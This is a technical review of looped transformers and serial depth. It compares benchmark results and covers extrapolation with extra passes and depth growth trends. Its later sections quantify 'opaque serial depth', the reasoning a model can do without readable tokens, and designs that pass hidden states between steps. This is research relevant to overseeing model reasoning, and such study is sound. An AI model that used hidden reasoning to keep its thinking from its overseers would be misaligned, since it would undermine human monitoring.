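| Gao and colleagues | About 2 × 10²² | 20 billion | 2 | Higher benchmark average, with more arithmetic |

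Anthropic has said that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, which is about 5,000 times what Loopie used in this comparison. Nobody has published a test of looping at equal compute near that scale.

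## Do loops improve reasoning more than their loss predicts?

Small looped models tend to score higher on reasoning tests than ordinary models with the same loss, although they recall no more facts. But they need two or three times as much compute to reach that loss. At equal compute, their advantage is reliable only on very simple reasoning exercises. Running extra passes after training can let a looped model solve longer problems, but the benefit is limited and hard to predict.

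### Many layers or many parameters?

Some reasoning problems need many layers but very few parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained small models on three artificial tasks. They compared a looped model, which runs a few layers several times, with two others. One runs the same layers once and has the same number of parameters. The other is an ordinary model with the same effective depth, which needs the same compute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for their smallest models.

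| Task | One layer, run once | One layer, looped | Ordinary model of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 passes) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| Following 32 hops through a text | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 passes) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| School-style maths in symbols | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 passes) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

In each case, a single layer's parameters were enough as long as the model could keep reusing them. Repeating a short procedure solves each of the three tasks, so they suit a loop unusually well.

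Looping can also help when a model has to combine facts it has memorized. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", an ordinary transformer first finds John Lennon in its early layers and then Yoko Ono in its later ones. If the fact about Lennon's wife is stored only in the early layers, the later layers can't use it. A looped model reuses the same parameters on each pass, so it can use a fact stored in them for either step.

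Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained models on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data stated every fact, but its two-step questions never used 5% of them. The models then had to answer two-step questions built from those unused facts, without writing out intermediate steps. A four-layer model run once failed completely, and so did an eight-layer model with the same compute as four layers run twice. The looped models learned to answer the questions, after about 7,000 epochs when the layers ran twice and about 2,000 when they ran four times.

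This is a clear advantage at equal compute in a kind of reasoning that ordinary models are known to do poorly. But it appeared only after training had repeated a small dataset thousands of times, long after the models had memorized their training questions. Pretraining repeats most text far less often.

### Looping does not add memory

More passes through the same layers don't seem to increase the number of facts a model can store. In *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the layers added by repetition "virtual logical depth". They trained models with 5 million to 20 million parameters to memorize a sequence of 640,000 random tokens. Larger models memorized more of it, but repeating a model's layers up to three times made almost no difference. A weakness of their memory formula is that it measures how confident the model's predictions are, not whether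 they are correct.

To test reasoning, the same study used synthetic maths problems of the kind that Ye's group designed, with up to 15 operations. A four-layer model with 50 million parameters solved 46.3% of the hardest problems without repetition and 62.1% with it. An ordinary 12-layer model with 150 million parameters solved 61.2%. The test had only 500 problems, so the looped model's one-point lead over the 12-layer model could be sampling error, but its 16-point gain from repetition is far too large to be. The effective depth that produced this gain is less clear, because the paper's definitions imply eight layers while its results give 12. More repetition didn't always help, and in one case accuracy fell when effective depth rose from 16 to 32.

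Zhu and colleagues, who developed Ouro, also found that looping helps reasoning more than memory. In their controlled experiments, models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but the looped models were much better at combining facts.

One result fits this pattern less neatly. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated a block of middle layers in trained models without further training. Simply running the block again usually made the models worse, but a better way of applying the repeated block improved scores. The largest gains were on knowledge-heavy tests, including 2.64 points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Such questions often need reasoning as well as facts, and extra passes might also help a model find facts it has already stored, even if they can't make room for more.

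### Huginn, task by task

Tests on real benchmarks are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues ran the finished Huginn model with different numbers of passes.

| Test | 4 passes | 8 passes | 16 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts (SciQ) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
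| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| Resolving pronouns (WinoGrande) | 55.2 | 55.6 | 57.8 | 59.4 |

Huginn needs only about eight passes for simple science questions, and most of its other scores stop improving at around 16. Its maths scores depend much more on the number of passes. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it solved none with one pass and 35% or 42% with 32, depending on the scoring method.

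These curves exaggerate the value of looping, because Huginn rarely ran with so few passes in training and performs badly with them. An early version scored 54% on the science facts with a single pass, while an ordinary model with the same number of parameters and the same training data scored 73%. It is fairer to compare that ordinary model with Huginn running all 32 passes. After 180 billion training tokens, Huginn solved 9.0% of the school maths problems and the ordinary model solved 1.8%.

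Geiping's group emphasizes this fivefold difference as evidence that looping helps reasoning in particular. But the maths gain was 7.2 percentage points, smaller than the 11.5-point gain on everyday situations and about the same as the 7.4-point gain on science facts. Huginn also used roughly nine times as much training compute.

The same paper includes scores for a model much closer to Huginn in training compute. This model, an ordinary one from the OLMo 2 family, has 32 billion parameters and, like Huginn, had trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn's training used about as much compute as a model of that size would need.

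| Test | Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 31.4 | 59.5 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 65.2 | 79.9 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 28.1 | 28.4 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice maths (MathQA) | 26.6 | 33.9 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 23.2 | 17.7 |

Huginn is far behind on knowledge and roughly level on maths and code, which is what a reasoning advantage combined with a small memory would produce. But the two models trained on different text, and a larger share of code and maths in Huginn's data could produce the same pattern, so the evidence is only suggestive.

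### Ouro against larger models

Ouro has the most impressive benchmark results of any looped model discussed here. Zhu and colleagues compared their two Ouro models, each using four passes, with ordinary models, some at least three times their size. The table shows the comparison with Qwen3, a family of open models, before either family had further training for reasoning.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
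|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| Competition maths (MATH500) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

The smaller Ouro model won with less than half the training compute of Qwen3 4B. Its first 3 trillion training tokens went through eight passes and the rest through four, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²³ operations by the standard formula, compared with about 8.6 × 10²³ for Qwen3 4B. If looping explained the whole result, it would have helped far more here than in the tests at equal compute.

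Differences in data probably explain much of it. Ouro's later training concentrated on high-quality text, maths and code, and its last 300 billion tokens included many questions with worked solutions. None of the ordinary models in the table trained on that mixture. The maths scores also seem to depend on how each model formats its answers. In the same comparison, a small Gemma 3 model solved 41% of the competition problems but only 2% of the school problems, which should be much easier.

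Ouro's lead over Qwen3 8B on competition maths also disappeared after both models were trained further to write out long reasoning. On AIME, a harder contest, Ouro 2.6B solved 64.7% of the 2024 problems and 50.3% of the 2025 problems on the first attempt, while Qwen3 8B solved 73.0% and 66.7%. Post-training can matter as much as architecture. Le and colleagues cite an experiment where a different kind of reinforcement learning raised the same Ouro model's score on MATH500 from 71.6% to 86.0%, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer.

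People have also credited the architecture of small recursive puzzle solvers for gains that came mostly from other parts of the method. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 2025 network with 27 million parameters, combines a part that updates slowly with one that updates quickly. It attracted attention for its scores on ARC-AGI, a test made of small coloured-grid puzzles. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, then varied the parts of the method separately and found that replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Most of the gain came from other parts, especially having the model refine its answer repeatedly during training. That refinement is also a kind of loop, so the result is evidence against the value of the two-speed design more than against the value of repetition.

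### Hidden steps in place of written ones

A loop might also substitute for written reasoning. Earlier methods for reasoning in hidden states matched written reasoning in very small models but fell behind it in larger ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) nearly closed this gap with the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

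Their method, LOTUS, works as follows:

1. It adds 150 blank tokens after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block stands for one step of the solution.
2. It runs the whole model over these tokens repeatedly, using six refinement passes. All 150 tokens update at the same time.
3. In training, it pushes the final state of each blank token toward the matching token in a written solution.
4. The model reads the final states and writes only the answer.

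LOTUS solved 70.0% of GSM8K, compared with 71.5% for the same base model trained to write out its steps and 38.3% for one trained to answer directly. Its hidden reasoning took 133 milliseconds per problem, compared with 339 for written reasoning. When the written solutions used full sentences instead of short expressions, the two methods scored 68.1% and 68.4%, and LOTUS was almost seven times faster in the reasoning phase.

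More passes, worked solutions and extra blank tokens all improved accuracy. Models trained with two, four and six passes solved 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0% of the problems. A six-pass model trained only on final answers solved 63.3%, so the worked solutions added about seven points. Using one blank token per step instead of 25 lowered accuracy to 49.7%.

This is good evidence that a loop can carry out several reasoning steps without writing them down, but about 99% of the solutions had no more than six steps, the number of blocks that Fan and colleagues provided. LOTUS also had to be trained on written solutions. On the main test it matched written reasoning but didn't exceed it, so it offers a faster way to reach a similar score rather than a new level of ability.

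### More passes than in training

A looped model would be especially valuable if a developer could train it on short problems and then run more passes to solve long ones. Kohli's group tested this by training several models on questions that chain together up to 12 memorized facts, then testing them on chains of up to 24.

The models had trouble with longer chains when they used the same number of passes as in training. With extra passes, a model trained with six passes handled chains of up to 14 facts. A model trained with eight reached 19 facts, as did one trained with a number that varied between two and eight. When each model was trained on chains up to the longest it could learn, extra passes helped only the models trained with more than four passes.

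Running the model with varied training for more than about 15 passes brought no further improvement. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between each model's score for the correct answer and its score for the closest rival. This gap grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. The gap shrank more slowly in the model with varied training. Supplying the input again on every pass, as Huginn does, didn't prevent the decline. Researchers call this decline overthinking, and *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that it can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

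The range of passes that works can be narrow. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a block that learned to identify connected points on paths of four points, using three passes. With six passes it worked perfectly on paths of 16 points, but it failed with fewer or more. A user would therefore need to know the right number of passes for each problem or have a reliable rule for stopping.

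Results can also differ greatly between training runs. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested binary addition on numbers longer than those in training. Some looped models remained accurate on much longer numbers, while others with the same design failed just beyond the training length. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.087 for models with 20 passes and 0.122 for models whose number of passes matched the input length. It was below 0.01 for ordinary models with 3 and 60 layers, but only because they all failed in similar ways. The paper scored each model at its best number of passes, so a poor stopping rule didn't cause the variation.

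In language models, extra passes have had much smaller effects. *UpLoop* (2026) added loops to a pretrained model, trained it with up to three passes and then ran it with four. The model's average score rose from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four, but the extra pass didn't help on every task. LOTUS's score fell from 70.0% to 69.3% when it used seven passes instead of six. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, that Huginn's performance levels off beyond the numbers of passes used in training.

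A developer therefore can't count on making a trained model reason much better by running its loop a hundred times. Extra passes helped most in models trained only on a single task that involves repeating one exact rule.

### The surplus at equal loss

The best estimate of the reasoning surplus comes from language models that Saunshi's group trained on 250 billion tokens of general text. One ordinary (unlooped) model had 24 layers and 1 billion parameters. Four looped models reached an effective depth of 24 layers by repeating a block of 12, 8, 6 or 4 layers. The group also trained ordinary models with 12, 8, 6 and 4 layers.

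They tested the models on 19 tasks in four groups: recalling facts, answering questions about a supplied text, solving maths word problems, and "reasoning primitives". The primitives are tiny exercises such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which need almost no knowledge.

Two of the looped models each happen to have nearly the same loss as a shallower ordinary model. The model with 8 layers run three times had a loss of 2.103 nats, compared with 2.099 for an ordinary 12-layer model. The model with 4 layers run six times had a loss of 2.174, compared with 2.169 for an ordinary 8-layer model. The table shows how many percentage points the looped model gained in each pair.

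| Tests | 8 layers × 3 against 12 ordinary layers | 4 layers × 6 against 8 ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Questions about a text | +3.9 | +3.5 |
| Maths word problems | +1.7 | +7.7 |
| Reasoning primitives | +19.6 | +23.9 |

Loss predicts factual recall almost perfectly, but reasoning is better than loss predicts. Saunshi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared checkpoints at equal loss throughout training, so the pattern doesn't depend on these two pairs.

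The surplus is large on the simple exercises and modest on maths. The model with 4 layers run six times scored 24.8 on the word problems, compared with about 17 predicted from its loss. An ordinary 12-layer model scored 26.7 with half the compute per token. A developer could therefore have gained most of the maths surplus with less compute by adding layers instead of looping.

### The surplus at equal compute

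Comparing the looped models with the ordinary 24-layer model shows what remains when compute is equal. Differences in scores are again in percentage points.

| | 12 layers × 2 | 8 layers × 3 | 6 layers × 4 | 4 layers × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, in nats | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.13 | +0.17 |
| Recalling facts | −1.9 | −2.7 | −3.0 | −4.5 |
| Questions about a text | −3.1 | −3.1 | −5.2 | −7.7 |
| Maths word problems | +5.0 | −0.9 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
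| Reasoning primitives | +3.7 | +7.8 | +8.6 | +9.4 |

The average difference on maths is zero. The five-point gain with two passes looks promising but seems fragile. Another model, with the same parameter count and compute as the 12 layers run twice, kept four separate layers at each end and ran four middle layers four times. It had a lower loss than the two-pass model but scored one point below the ordinary model on maths, though it gained nine points on the reasoning primitives.

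Only the reasoning primitives improve in every looped design, by about seven points on average across the four designs in the table. A second comparison at equal compute suggests that looped models also do slightly better on ordinary benchmarks than their loss predicts. Le and colleagues report that a fixed two-pass model in the Mixture-of-Recursions study had a loss 0.026 nats higher than an ordinary model's but scored 0.3 points higher on average across benchmarks.

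Extra depth can't explain the surplus in the table, because the looped models and the ordinary one all have 24 effective layers. Repeating the same layers seems to favour reasoning. Saunshi's group tested this by training an ordinary 24-layer model with a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. The penalty barely changed the loss but raised the maths score from 29.3 to 36.4 and the primitives score from 47.5 to 57.2. Other settings raised the maths score by only two to four points, and one lowered the primitives score by five, so the best result may be partly luck.

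If the effect holds in larger models, developers could gain some reasoning ability without a loop, extra depth or a higher loss. A forecast based on loss would miss that gain. But these models used only about 1.5 × 10²¹ training operations, and nobody has shown that the effect persists in a model trained with tens of thousands of times more compute.

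## How fast has serial depth grown, and how far could it move at once?

Open models have become deeper slowly, and if past patterns continue, their depth would double about every three and a half years. A developer can double the depth of a single model by looping it. Designs that feed hidden states back into the model could make it hundreds of times deeper, but the models tested so far seem to use only a small part of that added depth.

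### Counting steps between readable tokens

Layer counts are hard to compare across architectures because researchers don't agree on what makes up one layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, 2026) counts elementary operations instead, to study how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. It defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of operations that a system can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, that chain is a single forward pass.

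To calculate the depth, they treat the network as a circuit whose gates work on numbers instead of bits. Each gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Adding n numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs and so on, takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps. Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output:

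- The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function.
- The second takes 4 steps, because it also has to add four numbers.
- The output takes 3 steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The depth is therefore 9. For a large model, the true depth is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds. These are the bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models, at each model's maximum text length.

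| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) changes two parts of the definition. First, a gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, which merges several operations into one step. Second, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to use it by predicting material that people can understand, and if developers haven't since turned it into a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the count, even if it makes the text hard to follow, so a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it.

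By this method, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half DeepMind's figure for the same model. The absolute numbers therefore mean little, and comparisons between models are useful only when the same method produced both figures.

### One model, once through and looped twice

Sheffield's group, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, also gives an approximation for ordinary transformers:

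depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 11 (rounded up) and 15, so each layer contributes 44 + 15 + 17 = 76 steps. The total is 1,976, about 1% more than the detailed count. The table shows how this total would change if a developer altered the model.

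| Version | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 26 × 76 | 1,976 |
| Twice the text length | 26 × 77 | 2,002 |
| Twice the width | 26 × 80 | 2,080 |
| All layers run twice | 52 × 76 | 3,952 |

Doubling the width quadruples the parameters in the layers but adds only 5% to the depth, whereas running the layers twice doubles the depth without adding parameters. An ordinary 52-layer model of the same width would have the same depth as the looped one, because the measure counts repeated layers the same as new ones.

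### The trend in ordinary models

Sheffield and colleagues compared open-weight models of different sizes and found that depth grew roughly as the fourth root of active parameters (the parameters a model uses for each token), with a fitted exponent of 0.26. The DeepMind bounds for the Gemma 3 family give a similar exponent, about 0.29.

Three steps turn this into a yearly rate:

1. Depth grows as N^(1/4), where N is the number of active parameters.
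2. Under Hoffmann's rule for dividing compute between parameters and data, N grows as the square root of training compute C. Depth therefore grows as C^(1/8).
3. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or 1.22.

At that rate, depth doubles every 3.4 years. A developer who follows the usual pattern needs 256 (2⁸) times as much compute to double a model's depth.

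The yearly rate is a projection, and actual growth seems to have been slower. Sheffield's group plotted the depth of open models against time and found little growth in recent years. GPT-3 had 96 layers in 2020, and 1.22-fold growth a year would have brought that to about 320 by 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model from 2026, has 61 layers.

The growth of active parameters may explain the gap. Mixture-of-experts models can add many parameters while using only a small share of them for each token. Developers also train many models on far more text than Hoffmann's rule recommends, which uses compute without making the models deeper. Qwen3 4B had about 9,000 training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

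Depth may have grown differently in closed models. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000 by their count, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. OpenAI has disclosed only that the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Models that look deeper than they are

Two recent open models stand out from the trend, and in both cases the extra depth comes from something other than more layers.

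Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 steps, so the 61 layers add 12,200. The procedure has no learned parameters and does very little arithmetic, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Leaving the procedure out shortens the longest chain by only 25%, because a different path through the network then becomes the longest.

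Kimi-K3 is a less clear case. It uses a form of attention that keeps a running summary of the text and updates it with each token. A circuit can compute these updates largely in parallel, so the depth rises moderately rather than in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield's group treats this extra depth as real but gives it less weight than the same depth from stacked layers.

Researchers also disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower than dense ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built an automatic calculator, which gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, but their example had only 28 layers, and they evaluated it on a text of 512 tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used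 the same calculator on the newer Gemma 4 family and got the opposite result, with 21,235 for a 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for a 31-billion-parameter dense model. The calculator follows the order of operations in the software and overstated the Gemma 3 depths by about 28%, so a more careful count might change the ranking.

A forecaster can't rely on this measure for small differences between designs. It also shows only the longest chain a model could use, and the studies of Llama and Qwen suggest that large models leave much of their depth unused on hard problems.

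### What a doubling is worth

At the projected rate, running a whole model twice instead of once adds as much depth as 3.4 years of ordinary growth, and running it four times adds as much as 6.9 years. If depth has grown more slowly than projected, each doubling equals more years of growth.

Running every layer twice doubles the compute per token. At fivefold growth a year, training compute doubles in about five months, which is much less time than those years.

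But a looped model doesn't gain 3.4 years of capability. An ordinary developer who waited that long would have 256 times the compute, enough under Hoffmann's rule to train a model with about 16 times as many parameters on 16 times as much text. The doubled depth would be a small part of the improvement.

A developer could also break the trend without looping. Stacking twice as many separate layers of the same width takes the same compute per token as looping twice, and narrower layers would take less. Depth has therefore grown slowly more because of developers' choices than because of any technical barrier. They have had little reason to build much deeper models, since extra layers barely improve loss at the usual ratios of width to depth.

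Existing looped models are not always much deeper than ordinary ones. Loopie has an effective depth of 54 layers, only an eighth more than the 48 layers of the ordinary model that Gao and colleagues compared it with. That difference equals about seven months of growth at the projected rate. The number of passes is also a poor guide to depth. Ouro 2.6B makes far fewer passes than Huginn but is deeper because it repeats 48 layers, while Huginn repeats 4.

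### Adding passes after training

The main difference between looped and ordinary transformers is that a developer could train a looped model with a few passes to save compute, then increase the number after training. If this worked without limit, depth could rise tenfold or more without a new pretraining run, and forecasters who track training compute would have no warning.

Some recent results suggest that a small step of this kind would take few resources. *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals* (2026) added loops to pretrained Qwen3 and Llama models during fine-tuning. Three passes through the repeated layers doubled the total compute and so roughly doubled the depth. With that setting, a 4-billion-parameter model scored higher on average than an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned without loops, which needs about the same compute per token. Scores levelled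 off beyond five passes, and three gave the best balance between score and compute.

*Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) increased depth without further training. A language model edited the weights of Ouro 1.4B, and the edited version stayed accurate for one pass beyond its trained depth. On two sets of maths problems, it did better at that depth than the original model with any number of passes. Going from four passes to five adds 25% to the depth, equal to about 13 months of growth at the projected rate.

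Neither result comes close to a tenfold increase. In earlier tests, extra passes helped a lot on narrow tasks with one repeated rule, but very little in general language models. Le and colleagues add that better scores with more passes don't prove that a model can go beyond its training, because it may already have been trained with that many passes. Huginn's training usually used between 10 and 80 passes, so good performance at 64 would not show that it can exceed the range it was trained on.

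The number of passes has also fallen as looped models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie. Gao's group stopped at two because further passes improved the model too little to justify the extra compute, which suggests that a developer training a very large model would also choose only a few passes.

Three models from three groups are weak evidence of a trend, and the groups had different aims. Geiping's group wanted to study how a model behaves when it can vary its computation, while Gao's group wanted the best model for a fixed training time. Gao and colleagues say that more passes may be worthwhile when inference compute is cheap or when a model can choose how many passes to make.

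There is also some evidence that the best number of passes can be higher. He et al. started from a block of 10 layers and sent each token to fewer experts as they added passes, which kept compute nearly constant. Their small model did best with five passes, which gave it an effective depth of 50 layers.

*Tying the Loop* (2026) notes that, under Parcae's scaling law, the number of passes should also increase together with training data. With compute growing fivefold a year, the best number of passes would nearly double every year. But the law holds the number of stored parameters fixed, and a frontier developer can add parameters too.

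### Feeding hidden states back into the model

Much larger increases are possible if a model carries hidden states from one token to the next. The table gives the longest chain for an 80-layer model over 1,000 tokens, counting each move through a layer or along the text as one link.

| Design | Longest hidden chain | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Once up the stack | 80 |
| Transformer looped twice | Twice up the stack | 160 |
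| Recurrent network | Up the stack and along the text | About 1,080 |
| Hidden state returned to the first layer | Up the whole stack for every token | 80,000 |

In a recurrent network, each layer passes a state to the same layer at the next token. A chain of serial steps can move up a layer or along to the next token, but never back down, so its maximum length is about the number of layers plus the number of tokens. If the model also returns its final state to the first layer at the next token, the chain can pass through every layer at every token, and its maximum length becomes the number of layers times the number of tokens.

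A looped transformer could also gain this kind of depth if its passes share space in the key-value cache. The first pass for a new token may then be able to read what the last pass for an earlier token stored. According to Sheffield and colleagues, depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

The best-known design of this kind is Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built from a small GPT-2 model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut takes the hidden state after the last layer, which would normally determine the next token, and feeds it back as input in place of a token. Hao's group first trained the model on written solutions and then replaced the written steps with hidden ones, one stage at a time.

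The experiments used up to six hidden steps on logic problems that require searching for a path through a network of facts. Including the pass that begins the written answer, the hidden chain is seven forward passes long, or 84 layers for a 12-layer model. That is much deeper than a single pass through the same model, but only about as deep as one pass through Llama 3.1 70B.

Accuracy rose as the model used more hidden steps, and Coconut did better on these problems than the same model trained to write its reasoning. Extra depth probably doesn't explain that lead, because the written version ran more forward passes in sequence, one for each token. Hao and colleagues argue that a hidden state can keep several possible paths open, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

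Training is the main obstacle to using many hidden steps. An ordinary transformer processes all the tokens of a training text at once, but Coconut needs n + 1 forward passes in sequence for n hidden steps. Training on 1,000 hidden steps this way would be extremely slow.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem. Its model writes ordinary tokens, but it also combines each token with the previous final hidden state before the next forward pass, which adds less than 1% to the compute per token. For most of training, the model runs as usual. In later batches, it makes two or three passes over the whole text, and each extra pass moves every hidden state one token further along. The team trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens.

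By the Redwood measure, the depth of this design equals the depth of one forward pass times the number of tokens, because the hidden state can carry information from token to token without passing through the written text. For a 420-token answer, the model would be 420 times as deep as an ordinary one.

A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that their model uses far less. For four maths solutions averaging 420 tokens, they tried to reproduce the model's internal keys and values without processing the tokens one by one. Three parallel passes came within about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes should not have been enough if the model relied on hidden chains hundreds of tokens long, so the depth it used was probably closer to three forward passes than to 420. However, training never went beyond three passes, and a different method might produce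 longer chains.

The gain in ability was also modest. After fine-tuning, the best version beat an ordinary model on three of four maths and coding tests, though the ordinary model had used about 1.6 times as much training compute. That saving equals three to four months of compute growth, whereas converting a 420-fold increase in depth into time at the projected rate would give about 30 years.

DiffusionGemma shows the same problem in a released model. It starts with a block of random tokens and refines the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on its current tokens and a set of vectors. If people can't interpret those vectors, the model's depth is 608,016, 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it is based on.

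Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to its eight most likely tokens without lowering the model's scores. If those tokens count as readable, the depth falls to 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. They do not establish which kinds of problem DiffusionGemma solves much better than Gemma, so a very large rise in nominal depth has not yet come with a clear jump in ability.

These multiples also compare only hidden chains. Wang and colleagues point out that their feedback does not lengthen the total chain of computation, since an ordinary transformer that writes 420 tokens also runs 420 forward passes in sequence. Their design passes more information between steps, a whole vector instead of a single token.

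## Does written reasoning already supply the missing depth?

Written reasoning already supplies the missing depth for most long problems. A model that writes out its reasoning performs thousands of times more sequential steps than one forward pass allows, and it can add more by writing for longer. Extra layers should still help when there is no time to write, or when a single step is too hard for one forward pass.

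### The serial budget of a 64-layer model

When a 64-layer model answers with a single token, the computation behind that token is at most 64 layers long. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, each forward pass needs the previous token as input, so the longest chain of computation runs through 10,000 × 64 = 640,000 layers.

| Layers | Tokens written, including the answer | Longest chain, in layers |
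|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 128 | 1 | 128 |
| 64 | 10,000 | 640,000 |
| 128 | 10,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 64 | 20,000 | 1,280,000 |

Doubling the layers doubles this budget, but written reasoning has already multiplied it by 10,000. At the projected rate, depth would take more than 40 years to grow by the same factor. Once a model can write that much, doubling its layers makes a task newly possible only if the task needs between 640,000 and 1.28 million layers in sequence.

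The developer can also get that doubling by having the existing model write twice as much. A 64-layer model that writes 20,000 tokens has the same budget as a 128-layer model that writes 10,000. The 64-layer model uses roughly the same compute, apart from the extra attention over a longer text, and doesn't need a new pretraining run. Anyone who expects a capability jump from doubled depth has to explain why longer written reasoning wouldn't produce the same jump.

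### How many written steps does a problem need?

The TC⁰ limit on fixed-depth models applies only to a single forward pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how far written steps raise that limit by comparing transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time.

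For any Turing machine, some transformer can simulate t steps by writing about t tokens. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* explains that the text then holds the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and that the model uses attention to look up what it needs. The proof makes much the same simplifying assumptions as the proofs for looped models.

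Conversely, if a transformer solves a problem by writing t tokens after an input of n tokens, a Turing machine can solve it in about t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Together, the two results put lower and upper bounds on how much the model gains from writing more.

| Tokens written | Rough number for a 1,000-token input | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
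| Proportional to log n | 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | All regular languages |
| Proportional to n² | 1 million | Connectivity in directed graphs |
| Any polynomial in n | No single number | Exactly the problems a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The 2023 paper left open whether a logarithmic number of steps might add a little power. In their 2025 paper on log-depth models, Merrill and Sabharwal credit Li and colleagues (2024) with the tighter result in the table. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^(log n) possible chains of length log n, a number polynomial in n. A circuit can therefore check all of them at the same time and keep the one the model would have written.

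On these problems, extra layers help more than extra tokens. A looped model that repeats its block about log n times can recognize every regular language and solve connectivity, while a model that writes the same number of tokens stays within TC⁰. To track five cups through a million moves described in text, the looped construction from the 2025 paper needs 20 passes through its block, or 169 layers in all. The standard written method records the arrangement after every move, which takes a million forward passes, or 64 million layers in sequence for a 64-layer model. The theorem rules out only chains of logarithmic length, so a better written method might need fewer tokens.

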